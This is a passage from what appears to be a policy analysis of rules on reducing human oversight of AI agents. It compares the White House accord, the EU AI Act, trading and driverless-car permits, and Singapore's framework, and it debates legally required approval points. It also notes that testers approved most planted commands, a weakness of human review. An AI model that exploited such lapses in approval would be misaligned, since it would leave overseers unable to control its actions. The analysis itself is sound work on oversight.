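In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could cover who may reduce human oversight of an agent, but the deadlines don't determine whether they will.

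| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it means for reducing supervision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The deployer must keep the oversight measures in the provider's instructions |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | Adding or removing a human approver doesn't by itself change a system's risk class |
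| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Binding | A firm may release one blocked order, after verification and authorisation |
| California's driverless permits | Binding | A company needs a separate permit to remove the safety driver |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Organisations should choose the points that need human approval |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Standards for internal controls are due in January 2027 |

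### Whether the law should fix approval points

Legislators could go further and list actions that no agent may take without a person's approval. Nobody under pressure could then waive the requirement, whether a tired engineer or a vendor changing its default settings. Companies that kept the check would also not lose business to competitors that had dropped it.

The objection to such laws is that they can compel a signature much more easily than attention. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, and a legal duty to sign off would not obviously have made them read more carefully. It might even make matters worse if a company treated the signature as proof of safety and blamed the person who signed when something went wrong. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop needs a real job to do.

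Some systems also act too fast for a person to approve each action in advance, so a law requiring that approval would in effect ban them. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a system that accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds. For such systems, they propose that software block anything outside fixed limits and notify a person afterwards.

The objection is strong against approvals that people have to give all day and much weaker against rare ones. The rules on biometric matches and blocked trades each apply to a single decision and require particular people to examine it, but they don't require evidence that those people did. A regulator could ask for that evidence, such as the share of planted errors that a company's reviewers catch. It could also require every reduction in oversight to have a named approver and an expiry time.

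In the migration, a law requiring separate approval before an agent deletes the original customer records would have added one decision for the company, which could have waited until morning. Requiring approval of every command would have changed nothing before 2 a.m., because the engineer was already approving each one.
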